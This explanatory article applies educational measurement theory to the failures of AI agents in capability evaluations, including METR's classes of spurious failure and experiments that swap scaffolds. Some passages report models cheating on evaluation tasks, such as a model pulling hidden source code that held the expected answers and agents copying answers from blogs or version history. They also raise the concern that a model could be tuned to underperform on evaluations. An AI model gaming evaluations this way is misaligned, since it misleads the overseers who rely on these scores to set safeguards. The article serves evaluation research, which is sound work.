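# Additional knowledge and skills as sources of irrelevant failure in AI agent evaluations

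## Target skills and the other skills a task demands

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the output. Developers and outside evaluators measure what agents can do by counting how many tasks they complete. But nearly every task demands more than the skill under test, so an agent can have that skill and still fail. Educational testers have dealt with the same problem for decades and have a method for listing the extra demands before anyone writes a task.

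A small example comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which agents rerun the code behind published scientific papers and report the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that the grading rejected an answer of 96.12 from the company's own model, Claude Opus 4.5, because the answer on file was 96.124991… The model's answer was correct to two decimal places, but to pass, it also had to guess how many decimals the grading program would accept, which CORE-Bench isn't meant to test. The article describes a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If the instructions call for a script but give no file path, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

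### The parts of an agent run

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns it into an agent. At each step, the scaffold assembles the model's input and reads its reply. The reply may contain a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, and supplies its arguments. The scaffold then runs the tool and adds the result or error message to the next input. This continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe runs ranging from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold.

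The environment is the machine, files, websites and services in which the agent works. Often it is a container, an isolated portion of a computer with a fixed allowance of memory and processor time. A separate program, the evaluation harness, starts the container, hands out the task, records what happens and grades the result. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the boundaries between these parts blur in practice, because many benchmarks ship with their own scaffold.

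The transcript is the full record of one run, including every input, output, tool call and tool result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Most agent benchmarks report only whether the outcome passed, so the agent that rounded its answer gets the same score as an agent that could not run the code at all.

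An agent is also limited by its model's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each command and result lengthens the history, so on a long task the scaffold eventually has to drop or summarize some of it, and the agent may later need the missing details.

### Irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness

The standard vocabulary for these failures is three decades old and was developed for tests of people. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick distinguished a score from the construct behind it, which is the ability or trait that testers want to learn about, such as knowledge of biology. The score is only an indicator of the construct. Validity depends on whether the evidence supports the meaning people give to the score, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

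Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from something other than the construct. It can raise or lower a score. Messick speaks of construct-irrelevant difficulty when something extraneous in the task makes it harder for some test-takers, so that a capable one fails. For example, poor readers and people with limited English score below what they know on a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when a clue in the format or a lucky familiarity with the material lets an incapable test-taker pass. A student may already know the passage in a reading test well, or a musician may have drilled the piece that an examiner sets for sight-reading.

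Agent evaluations can be too hard or too easy for reasons unrelated to the target skill. Kirgis and colleagues list missing tools and overly strict grading among the causes of scores that understate capability. As examples of tasks made too easy, they cite cybersecurity agents that found the answers to their challenges in online blogs, and note that an agent may fix a bug by copying the patch from the project's version history.

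Messick describes this unwanted variance as reliable, meaning that it recurs when the test is repeated. Bad luck tends to even out over repeated attempts, but a poor reader will still read poorly, and an agent that habitually rounds to two decimals will probably round again. Anthropic makes a related point about computing resources. If several attempts fail because the machine is short of memory, they are not independent evidence, and running more attempts on the same machine does not help. When a leading model fails a task on all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers suspect a problem with the task before they suspect the model.

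A different fault is to test too little of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. This can happen even when a test demands no extraneous skills. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether an agent can write code that a software project would accept, but grade only whether the code passes its tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems. An agent's score may therefore accurately measure its ability to pass tests but provide little information about whether its code is readable and maintainable.

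The remedies for incomplete coverage and irrelevant variance conflict, because designers cover more of a construct by adding to the task, usually by making it more like real work, but reduce irrelevant variance by removing things from it. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment. He considered irrelevant variance an especially important concern in "authentic" simulations of real tasks, where people respond to many kinds of clues in the setting. Agent tasks, with their live websites and half-documented code, have some of the richest settings of any tests.

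A score can therefore also rise after practice without becoming less valid. The National Academies, discussing school testing, observe that getting students used to a test's format can validly raise a score that was invalidly low, because it removes anxiety without changing their knowledge of the subject. Drilling the answers would also raise the score, but would make it worse evidence of that knowledge.

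### From a claim to a task

Messick's categories are easiest to apply to a test that already exists. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond addressed the same concern at the design stage with evidence-centered design, a method they developed at Educational Testing Service, where Messick worked. Mislevy and Riconscente (2005), in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, trace the method's central chain of reasoning to three questions of Messick's: what knowledge, skills or other attributes to assess, what behavior would reveal them, and what tasks would bring out that behavior. The designer answers them in that order, producing a claim, the evidence for it, and a task. A designer who starts with an interesting task and only afterwards asks what it measures may find that it measures several things at once.

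Mislevy and Riconscente compare reasoning from a test result to an argument in court. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one. This is evidence of theft given a warrant, a general reason to connect the observation with the claim (people who steal cars tend to drive them away). But there could be another explanation, such as a friend having lent the defendant a different red car that day. Similarly, a student might get an addition question wrong because they cannot add or because they could not read the question. Any skill that a task requires but is not meant to test is a possible explanation for any failure on it. Mislevy and Haertel's *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (2006) accordingly places the additional skills that a task requires under two headings of the argument, claims and alternative explanations.

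The method divides the work into five layers. In domain analysis, designers collect what is known about the subject, including its concepts, tools and marks of good work. In domain modeling, they arrange this material as an argument in ordinary prose. In the conceptual assessment framework, they turn the argument into specifications for variables, scoring procedures and statistical models. Assessment implementation covers writing the tasks and scoring programs, and assessment delivery covers giving the test and reporting the scores. Mislevy and Riconscente expect designers to go back and forth between layers rather than follow them strictly in order.

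Design patterns belong to domain modeling. A design pattern is a structured form on which designers record, without technical detail, what they want to claim, what would count as evidence, and what else a task might demand. Designers fill it in before they develop statistical models or specific tasks, while their plans are still easy to change.

### Where design patterns came from

The architect Christopher Alexander introduced design patterns in the 1970s. Each pattern describes a recurring problem in buildings and towns and the core of a solution, which can be reused without ever producing the same building twice. Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s. Principled Assessment Designs for Inquiry (PADI), a project involving the research institute SRI International and several universities, then brought it into assessment. PADI began in 2001–02 with funding from the US National Science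 Foundation.

PADI addressed a problem in school science testing. National standards called for students who could plan an investigation or judge the quality of data, but familiar standardized tests had difficulty capturing such skills. Writing better tests required knowledge of science, teaching, statistics and software that one person rarely has. In *Design Patterns for Assessing Science Inquiry*, Mislevy, Hamel and colleagues (2003) proposed design patterns as a common document for these specialists and published a small starting set. They warned that the patterns would not ensure good tests if the people using them lacked some training in assessment.

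According to that report, the PADI team extracted its first patterns from tasks that classrooms were already using successfully in GLOBE, an environmental science program. Designers could then use those patterns to plan new tasks and foresee their extra demands, but that foresight came partly from experience with existing tasks.

### What goes into a design pattern

The forms abbreviate "knowledge, skills and abilities" as KSAs, a term from industrial psychology. A focal KSA, or target skill, is one that the assessment should support a claim about. An additional KSA, or additional skill, is another that success on the task may require. *Using the Principled Assessment Design in Inquiry (PADI) System* (Vendlinski, Haertel and colleagues, 2013), a manual for users of the project's software, lists 22 attributes in a full design pattern and identifies eight as necessary to the argument. Its table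 of essentials has nine rows because it also includes narrative structures, the storylines that connect the questions in a scenario. The table below defines the eight, with entries from the 2003 pattern for evaluating the quality of scientific data.

| Attribute | What the designer records | Evaluating the quality of scientific data |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the target skill matters, and why the evidence bears on it | Students should not take data at face value; they should check them against what they know of the instruments and procedures |
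| Focal KSAs | The skills that the claim is about | Judging data quality; knowing what kinds of error cause anomalies |
| Additional KSAs | Other skills that success may require | Knowledge of the topic, of measuring devices and of particular graphs; verbal ability, if the answer is verbal |
| Potential observations | Features of a student's work that give evidence of the target skill | The student identifies outliers and proposes explanations for them |
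| Potential work products | The forms in which students can produce that evidence | A written or spoken explanation; a new graph; a choice from a list |
| Potential rubrics | Rules for turning the work into a score | A general scoring guide from GLOBE |
| Characteristic features | What every task from the pattern must contain to bring out the evidence | Some data, with or without anomalies |
| Variable features | What may differ between tasks, to change their difficulty or focus | The amount of data; how subtle the anomaly is; how familiar the measurements are |

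A work product, such as an essay, is easy to confuse with an observation, which is a quality of that product. Which quality counts depends on the target skill. Mislevy and Riconscente give the example of an essay about a chemical process. A designer assessing writing looks at the logical flow of the paragraphs, while one assessing chemistry looks at whether the process is correct and may ignore the prose. Rubrics put that choice into practice, so they can also introduce an additional skill, as the decimals did in CORE-Bench.

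Characteristic features are those a task must have to elicit the target skill. For example, a task can't elicit skill at revising a scientific model unless it contains a flawed model. Variable features are those the designer can change. They matter most for additional skills, because changing them can increase, reduce or avoid a task's incidental demands. One variable feature in the PADI literature is the amount of "scaffolding," which there means help for a student, not an agent's software.

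### The rule for additional skills

The manual's simplest example is a test of adding two-digit numbers, where the target skill is addition. If only a proficient reader can follow the written questions, reading is an additional skill, and the tester can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two skills was missing.

The other example shows how a design decision can introduce an additional skill. Suppose the target is interpreting data. The form in which students receive the data is a variable feature, so the designer must choose it. If the designer chooses a bar graph, students also need to be able to read bar graphs, which is not part of the target. The designer can include directions for reading the graph. Another option is to present the same data in both a table and a graph, so that students can use whichever they can read. The designer can also make the task harder in ways that concern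 the target, by adding data points or by replacing a linear pattern with a quadratic or exponential one.

Decisions like this create new demands, so one pass over the list of additional skills is not enough. Vendlinski and colleagues suggest brainstorming these skills at the start, alongside the target skills, and returning to them after choosing observations and work products. The manual also offers prompts for identifying additional skills, grouped into categories from universal design, an approach to making tests accessible to people with different needs.

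A support is a change, such as the directions for the bar graph, that lowers the demand for an additional skill without helping with the target skill. Simpler wording in a science scenario is another example, since it makes the text easier for a struggling reader and leaves the science as hard as before. Whether something is a support therefore depends on the target. In Mislevy and Riconscente's example, a formula sheet is a sensible aid if the target is applying formulas to practical situations, but it gives the answer away if the target is remembering them.

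According to the manual, an additional skill is a potential threat to validity unless the designer minimizes or avoids the demand for it, supports it, or knows that the people taking the test have enough of it. In the last case, the designer can leave the demand in the task "without degrading the validity of inferences for this population." For example, a reading-heavy arithmetic test can be fair to a class of fluent readers. By Messick's definition, irrelevant difficulty distorts scores when it makes the task harder for some people, and a demand that everyone meets easily doesn't lower anyone's score.

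This permission covers only one population, though, and depends on the designer's knowledge rather than an assumption. Mislevy and Riconscente are less strict, telling designers to decide which additional skills to assume, which to avoid and which to measure jointly with the target. Joint measurement is a real alternative. BioKIDS, a biology curriculum in the PADI project, tracked content knowledge and inquiry skills as separate variables. Joint measurement requires tasks and a statistical model that can separate the skills, which is impossible with a single pass-or-fail result.

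A designer can satisfy some parts of the rule while writing the test, for example by simplifying a text or adding a table next to a graph. Finding out whether the test-takers can already read bar graphs requires evidence about them, from an earlier test or a trial run.

### Four suspects in agent tasks

Four additional demands come up again and again in agent evaluations.

- **Tool-call format:** a model may know exactly which command it wants and still leave out a required field, so that the tool rejects the call.
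- **Scaffold:** the software around the model may lack a necessary tool or give instructions that conflict with those of the benchmark.
- **Environment:** a container can run out of memory, or a website can stop responding, while the agent is doing the right thing.
- **Context length:** on a long task the history can outgrow the context window, and an early result that the agent still needs may drop out of it.

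Evaluators disagree about which of these to excuse. The instructions for auditing tool failures in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) attribute a malformed call to misuse by the agent, on the grounds that a tool that rejects bad input is working properly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) excludes runs that could not be scored because of infrastructure failures from some of its analyses. It counts an invalid tool call as the agent's failure, and also an exhausted budget if the agent is to blame for it. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, list tool-use errors among the things that make a score understate true capability. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because what counts as an additional skill depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

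The choice matters when a score helps to assign a model to a capability level. A capability level is a defined degree of ability, for example at cyberattacks, and developers often attach safety measures to it. Irrelevant difficulty in a school test mostly harms the student, but in an AI evaluation it can harm other people, since a model that scores too low may go into use with lighter safeguards than its real ability calls for. The evaluation organization METR uses the term spurious failure for a failure that is easy to fix and does not reflect the model's underlying capability. If an evaluator can fix a failure easily, a user with a better scaffold may well be able to do the same. Evaluators try to fix such failures before users do through elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capability with better prompts, tools or training.

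When a model is close to a threshold, a few spurious failures can put it below. Suppose a level starts at 30 successes in 50 tasks, and a model has the target skill for 32 of them. If it fails three of those because of malformed tool calls, it scores 29 and falls below the level.

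## How an unrelated demand lowers a score, and when it stops being unrelated

A model that fails three tasks in fifty because of malformed tool calls scores six percentage points lower than it otherwise would. The drop can be much larger when a task has several extra demands or repeats the same one many times.

### Multiplying the demands

In a conjunctive model, a run succeeds only if the agent meets every demand of the task. A compensatory model lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, as when an essay with good ideas scores well despite bad spelling. Agent tasks with pass-or-fail grading are mostly conjunctive. On Terminal-Bench, for example, a script in the wrong folder can fail no matter how good the code is.

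Suppose also that the demands are independent, so that an agent's success on one is no guide to its success on another. Then the pass rate is a product:

pass rate = T × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₖ

Here T is the success rate on the target skill alone, and each A is the rate at which the agent meets one of the k additional demands.

Suppose a model has a target success rate of 0.80 on a task with four additional demands, such as tool-call format, scaffold, environment and context length. If the model meets each demand 95% of the time, its pass rate is 0.80 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.65. A 5% failure rate looks tolerable for any one demand, but together the four lower the pass rate by 15 percentage points.

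A single demand can lower the score as much if it recurs. Suppose the same model makes 50 tool calls per task, and 0.5% of its calls are malformed in a way the run can't recover from. The chance of making all 50 calls without such an error is 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.78, and the pass rate is 0.80 × 0.78, or 0.62.

If a capability level starts at a pass rate of 70%, this model's target skill alone would put it well inside the level, but either set of additional demands drops it below. With the malformed calls, whether the model reaches the level also depends on the length of the task, because its pass rate falls from 70.2% at 26 calls to 69.9% at 27.

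More runs won't reveal the mistake. METR's example protocol for evaluating dangerous autonomous capabilities covers an evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator should either repeat the tasks until it doesn't, correcting for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. But a thousand independent runs of the model that scores 0.62 would give an interval of about 0.59 to 0.65, and the evaluator would confidently place it below 0.70. To catch such problems, the protocol separately has someone read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and check that the task, scoring, infrastructure or scaffolding didn't cause the failure.

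### Bounds on a corrected pass rate

The multiplication uses success rates that evaluators rarely know. They usually have an overall pass rate and many transcripts, and they want to infer the target skill from these.

Let p be the observed pass rate and s the share of all runs that failed for an additional reason, such as a crash. Suppose that of 100 runs, 60 passed, 10 crashed and 30 failed without crashing. Preventing the crashes can change only 10 results, so the corrected pass rate lies between 0.60, if all 10 runs would have failed anyway, and 0.70, if all 10 would have passed. In general, the corrected rate lies between p and p + s.

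If crashing is independent of whether a run would otherwise have passed, the crashed runs would have passed at the same rate as the 90 others, of which 60 passed. The corrected rate is then a single figure inside that range, p/(1 − s), which here is 0.60/0.90, or 0.67.

If a fraction p of runs pass and a fraction s crash, counting the crashed runs as failures gives a score of p, counting them as passes gives p + s, and excluding them gives p/(1 − s). Excluding them is right only if they would otherwise have passed at the same rate as the rest.

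Sometimes the bounds settle a decision without any need to argue over particular runs. If the cut-off were 0.75, this model would miss it even if all ten crashed runs counted as passes. At 0.70, all ten would have to have passed. At 0.65, the model would need five of the ten, so someone would have to fix the fault and run those tasks again.

Failing an unrelated demand is often not independent of failing the task itself, because the same run might have failed the task anyway. For example, an agent may write a wasteful program that exhausts the container's memory, and that program may also have been wrong. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), removing crashes did not necessarily raise scores.

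Skills are also correlated. A model that is poor at following a tool's format may well be poor at following the task's instructions, and hard tasks tend to be long, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose half of the tasks take 10 tool calls and the model has the target skill for all of them, while the other half take 90 calls and it has the skill for 60%. The averages are 0.80 and 50 calls, as before. With the same 0.5% rate of fatal calls, the model passes 95% of the short tasks and 38% of the long ones, or 0.667 overall instead of 0.62. A fatal call ends 20.6% of the runs. Dividing 0.667 by 0.794 gives a corrected rate of 0.84, which is higher than the true rate of 0.80. The formula overestimates because it assumes the runs that ended in a fatal call would otherwise have passed at the same rate as the rest, when the rest are mostly easy tasks.

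The error can also go the other way. A persistent agent that is close to a solution is more likely to fill its context window than one that gives up after five steps. If the runs that hit a fault are better than average, the true rate is closer to p + s.

METR faced the same three-way choice in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In the disputed runs, the model appeared to succeed but had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting these runs as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400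 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding the runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Undeserved passes like these also widen the bounds. If a share f of runs passed only through an exploit or a lucky guess, the lower bound falls from p to p − f. An evaluator who examines only the failures will not find those runs. METR acknowledged this in its November 2025 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Some failures came from ambiguous instructions, and others from tasks that assumed the agent had means it lacked. Excluding those seven tasks raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had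 investigated only failed runs.

Dropping those tasks raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by about the same proportion, 28%. So the broken tasks had hardly affected the comparison between the two models. They would matter more when comparing one model's estimate with a fixed threshold, because they would lower the estimate but not the threshold.

### The same skill under different claims

Which demands count as additional depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that accurately solves International Math Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The paper calls something directly measurable, such as accuracy on those textbook questions, a criterion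 rather than a construct.

The distinction applies to the model that scored 0.62. The claim that this agent, with this scaffold, completes about 62% of tasks like these is about a criterion, so the malformed calls are part of the result. The malformed calls become a rival explanation for the score when the claim is about a construct, such as the claim that this model lacks the ability to complete 70% of the tasks.

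People who set safety thresholds often want to know what a model could do if other people used or modified it. METR argues for measuring this reachable capability in its March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. Someone who steals the model, or an employee of the developer, can fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). Even if the model is secure against theft, many users will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what they might achieve. An outside evaluator may also worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the evaluation's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant capabilities, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

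A bug in the scaffold provides no lasting protection, because outsiders can replace the scaffold. But almost any failure might be fixable with enough effort, which makes it hard to decide which ones to discount. METR's protocol uses the test of whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance.

A company about to buy an agent has less use for that number. Its staff will use the scaffold that comes with the agent, and every flaw in the scaffold will slow them down. *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A researcher deciding which of these jobs to hand over needs to know how often the whole system succeeds, regardless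 of what the model might do with better software.

Faults outside a model can lower its score substantially. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by Epoch AI, which ran the same open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 companies that host it. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy was around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Across the models Epoch AI tested, the causes included rate limits, cut-off responses and lower token limits than advertised. An evaluator of the model would want to remove these faults, but they are part of the service that customers of the worse hosts receive.

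Excusing too many failures can also overstate a system's ability. METR has found that agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings, where agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Excusing more failures would widen that gap. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for testing models rather than the harnesses people use, and asks it to test both. The two kinds of result can differ in quality, since scores may rank whole systems consistently but not the models inside them.

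Others would count coping with faults as part of the target. Real work often involves broken links and misleading error messages, and a capable worker gets around them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An evaluator who excuses every failure to adapt would therefore stop measuring much of what separates newer models from older ones.

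A model's ability to recover from malformed tool calls can greatly affect its score. Suppose 2.5% of its calls are malformed, five times the earlier rate. If each one ended the run, a model with a target success rate of 80% would pass only 23% of tasks with 50 calls. If the model reads the error message and repairs the call four times out of five, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.5% and the pass rate rises to 62%. Whether to excuse the malformed calls it fails to repair depends on whether the evaluation's claim about the model includes the ability to repair them. This is one reason auditors' rules about malformed calls conflict.

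But this argument doesn't cover every fault. An agent can respond to an error message, but not to a container that shuts down and ends the run. Accidental faults also make a poor test of recovery, because one model may encounter more of them than another. An evaluator who wants to measure recovery should give every model the same faults, which in a design pattern would make them a characteristic feature of the task. METR makes a similar distinction in describing its early task suite. It aimed to isolate the abilities to reason, explore and recover from errors, and to avoid cases where the result depends heavily on tooling or on the model's "disposition," meaning its habits.

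One set of runs can support several claims if the evaluator reports each claim separately. In the example with ten crashes, 0.60 is the system's score as it ran, and 0.60 to 0.70 is the range the model might have scored without the crashes. The evaluator should choose the claim before seeing the scores, because afterward they may be tempted to choose whichever claim gives the more convenient number.

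### METR's three classes of failure

METR's guidelines give a procedure for measuring reachable capability. The evaluator uses a development set of tasks to improve the agent and a test set for the final score. The first step is basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, then giving it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks within its context window. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three classes.

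| Class | Defining property | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying capability; a small fix removes it and works on nearly all other tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits without checking, with plenty of budget left | Fix every case, including those on the test set |
| Real failure | No obvious fix, and unclear whether elicitation would help | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in its context | Make a good-faith effort on the development set; leave what remains on the test set |
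| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for a given task or kind of task, but the fix may cause problems elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; a browsing tool needs special code for certain websites | Either treat as spurious, or work on it in the development set and leave what remains on the test set |

The evaluator keeps working on the development set until they have dealt with all spurious failures and all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator may stop after addressing the five most important causes.

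When a spurious failure appears on the test set, the guidelines allow the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. These remedies can give different scores. If the ten crashed runs in the earlier example all counted as successes, the model would score 0.70, which is the upper bound and the cautious figure to use for a safety threshold. Rerunning them might give a lower score, because several might have failed anyway.

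Whether a failure is spurious or real depends largely on whether its fix would work across tasks. A failure caused by not knowing the current date is spurious, because adding one line to every prompt would fix it, while a failure caused by lacking a hint that matters for only one task is real. METR applies the same reasoning when a browsing tool fails to display part of a particular web page. It classes this as a tradeoff because a fix for one page may not work on the next, even though the problem looks like a bug and the guidelines otherwise count all bugs as spurious.

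Requiring advice to help on every task helps prevent it from giving away answers, since such advice is unlikely to contain the solution to any one task. The requirement is a less reliable test of whether a skill is additional. A standing reminder to check one's work would also help on nearly every task, and METR lists it as a remedy for a spurious failure. But if the evaluation is meant to show that an agent can work unsupervised, remembering to check is arguably part of the target skill, and the reminder supplies it. A support in a design pattern must not reduce the demand on the target skill, and one that helps on every task may still do so.

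METR also gives some practical signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and GPT-4, a model of the time, should be able to learn to identify examples accurately. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a bad habit that a little training might remove. But misjudging a token budget in both directions is a real failure, because no single correction would fix it.

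METR lists failure to follow simple formatting as spurious, which covers malformed tool calls. Environment crashes and scaffold bugs are also spurious. Failures involving context length can be spurious, tradeoffs, or real. A failure is spurious if a wrongly set token limit stops the run early. It is a tradeoff if the agent fills the window with overly long summaries, because shorter ones might omit something important. METR calls the failure real if a long task produces more necessary information than the agent can compress into the window. An evaluator can list "context length" as an additional demand before testing, but would need the transcript to tell which of these happened.

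The guidelines make it harder to discount a success as spurious than a failure. Excluding or repeating runs because of spurious failures must not lower the total score, and METR regards a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. A success can be discounted only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if a new human attempt shows that the task is significantly easier than the original attempt suggested. These rules suit an evaluator who is worried about missing a dangerous capability, but would be a poor fit for a buyer.

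METR said it had not yet conducted a full evaluation using this method, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are natural clusters or behave as it expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." In an overview of the same resources, METR added that the method could overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, or underestimate it if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure that someone can correct.

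### What METR does now

Parts of the 2024 procedure are still in use. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated during 2026, staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and make "any tweaks needed to address spurious failures." They then run a larger test set, with six attempts at each task and about a thousand runs in total. This could theoretically take a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review runs that software or staff have flagged for possible cheating. The description doesn't mention real failures or tradeoffs as separate classes.

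The development set lets METR find some faults by watching an agent fail, then remove them before the runs that count. It finds other faults only later. In January 2026, METR changed or removed tasks in its suite, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

The following month, METR published a comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researcher looked for tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than METR's and read those transcripts. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained newlines or spaces, so the researcher re-scored those runs. GPT-5 in Codex also ended many runs by offering further help. Codex normally has a user who can reply, but these runs had none. The 2024 guidelines list this kind of mistake, assuming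 that a human is there to do part of the work, among the spurious failures.

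## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

If one model attempts the same tasks in two scaffolds and its scores differ by more than chance, the difference comes from the scaffolds. METR ran this kind of experiment when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. Several research groups ran larger ones in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One group traced about a quarter of the variation in scores to the scaffold, while another traced 0.3%. Most of the conflict comes from how the groups calculated these shares, but some of it is real.

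### What a swap replaces

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness, their word for a scaffold, as three procedures. C builds the context, which is everything the model sees at a given step. U executes the model's action and updates the state of the run. T decides when to stop. At each step t, the harness and the model do the following:

cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

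Here sₜ is the state, which includes the history, files, environment and remaining budget. The harness turns the state into a context cₜ, and the model π produces an action aₜ. Executing that action on task x yields an observation oₜ and a new state. The sign ~ means that the result is partly random. Tool-call format involves both C, which describes the tools to the model, and U, which parses and runs the model's calls. T can end a run before the model has answered.

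When experimenters swap one harness for another, they keep the tasks, environments, exact model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds (numbers that initialize the random choices in a run) the same. The whole harness changes at once, including its prompts, tool formats, retry and stopping rules, and output length limits, so the experimenters can't tell from a higher score which of these changes helped.

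Even experiments that swap one finished harness for another need to change some default settings. Wang and colleagues found that a limit on output length in one harness, OpenClaw, cut off tool calls on 15 of 32 calculation tasks, so they raised it. They also raised another harness's limit on rounds of tool use from about 11 to 200. If they had kept the defaults, the effects of these limits would have looked like differences in the quality of the harnesses.

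### Splitting the variation in scores

To measure how much the harness matters, the same researchers run every model in every harness several times and write each mean score as a sum:

score = μ + α(model) + β(harness) + γ(model, harness) + ε(run)

The overall average is μ. The model effect α is a model's average across all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect β is a harness's average across all models minus μ. The interaction γ is the average for a particular model and harness pair minus the sum of μ, α and β, and ε is a single run's result minus its pair's average. Squaring α, β, γ and ε and summing each over all the runs gives four amounts that add up to the total variation, so each can be expressed as a share of it.

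The interaction matters because a harness can help one model and hurt another. Suppose model A scores 60 in the first harness and 70 in the second, while model B scores 50 and 40. Both harnesses average 55, so the harness effect is zero, even though changing the harness moved each model's score by 10 points. The model accounts for 80% of the variation in scores and the interaction for the other 20%. Wang and colleagues therefore add the harness effect and the interaction together when they report how much the harness matters.

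### Five models in five harnesses

The main experiment ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in each of five harnesses: OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code. Each of the 25 model-harness pairs attempted 107 medical tasks with three seeds, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks covered clinical calculation, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and working in hospital web portals.

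Averaged over the four kinds of task, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 24% of the variation:

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data processing | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Web portals | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

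The harness mattered most for the patient histories, which are too long for a single context window. Repeated runs varied most in data processing, where the best pair succeeded only 10% of the time, so a few lucky runs could change the ranking.

No harness was best in all 20 combinations of model and task type. The leading harness beat the runner-up by more than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only two of them, and in both it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B. An evaluator who wanted to use the best harness for each model would therefore often be unable to tell which one that was.

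### Wrong answers and missing answers

An agent can score zero because it gave a wrong answer or because it never gave one. Wang and colleagues separated these cases in tasks on clinical calculation and patient histories. For each model, they measured how much the share of runs ending in an answer varied between harnesses, and compared this with how much scores varied on the questions every harness had answered.

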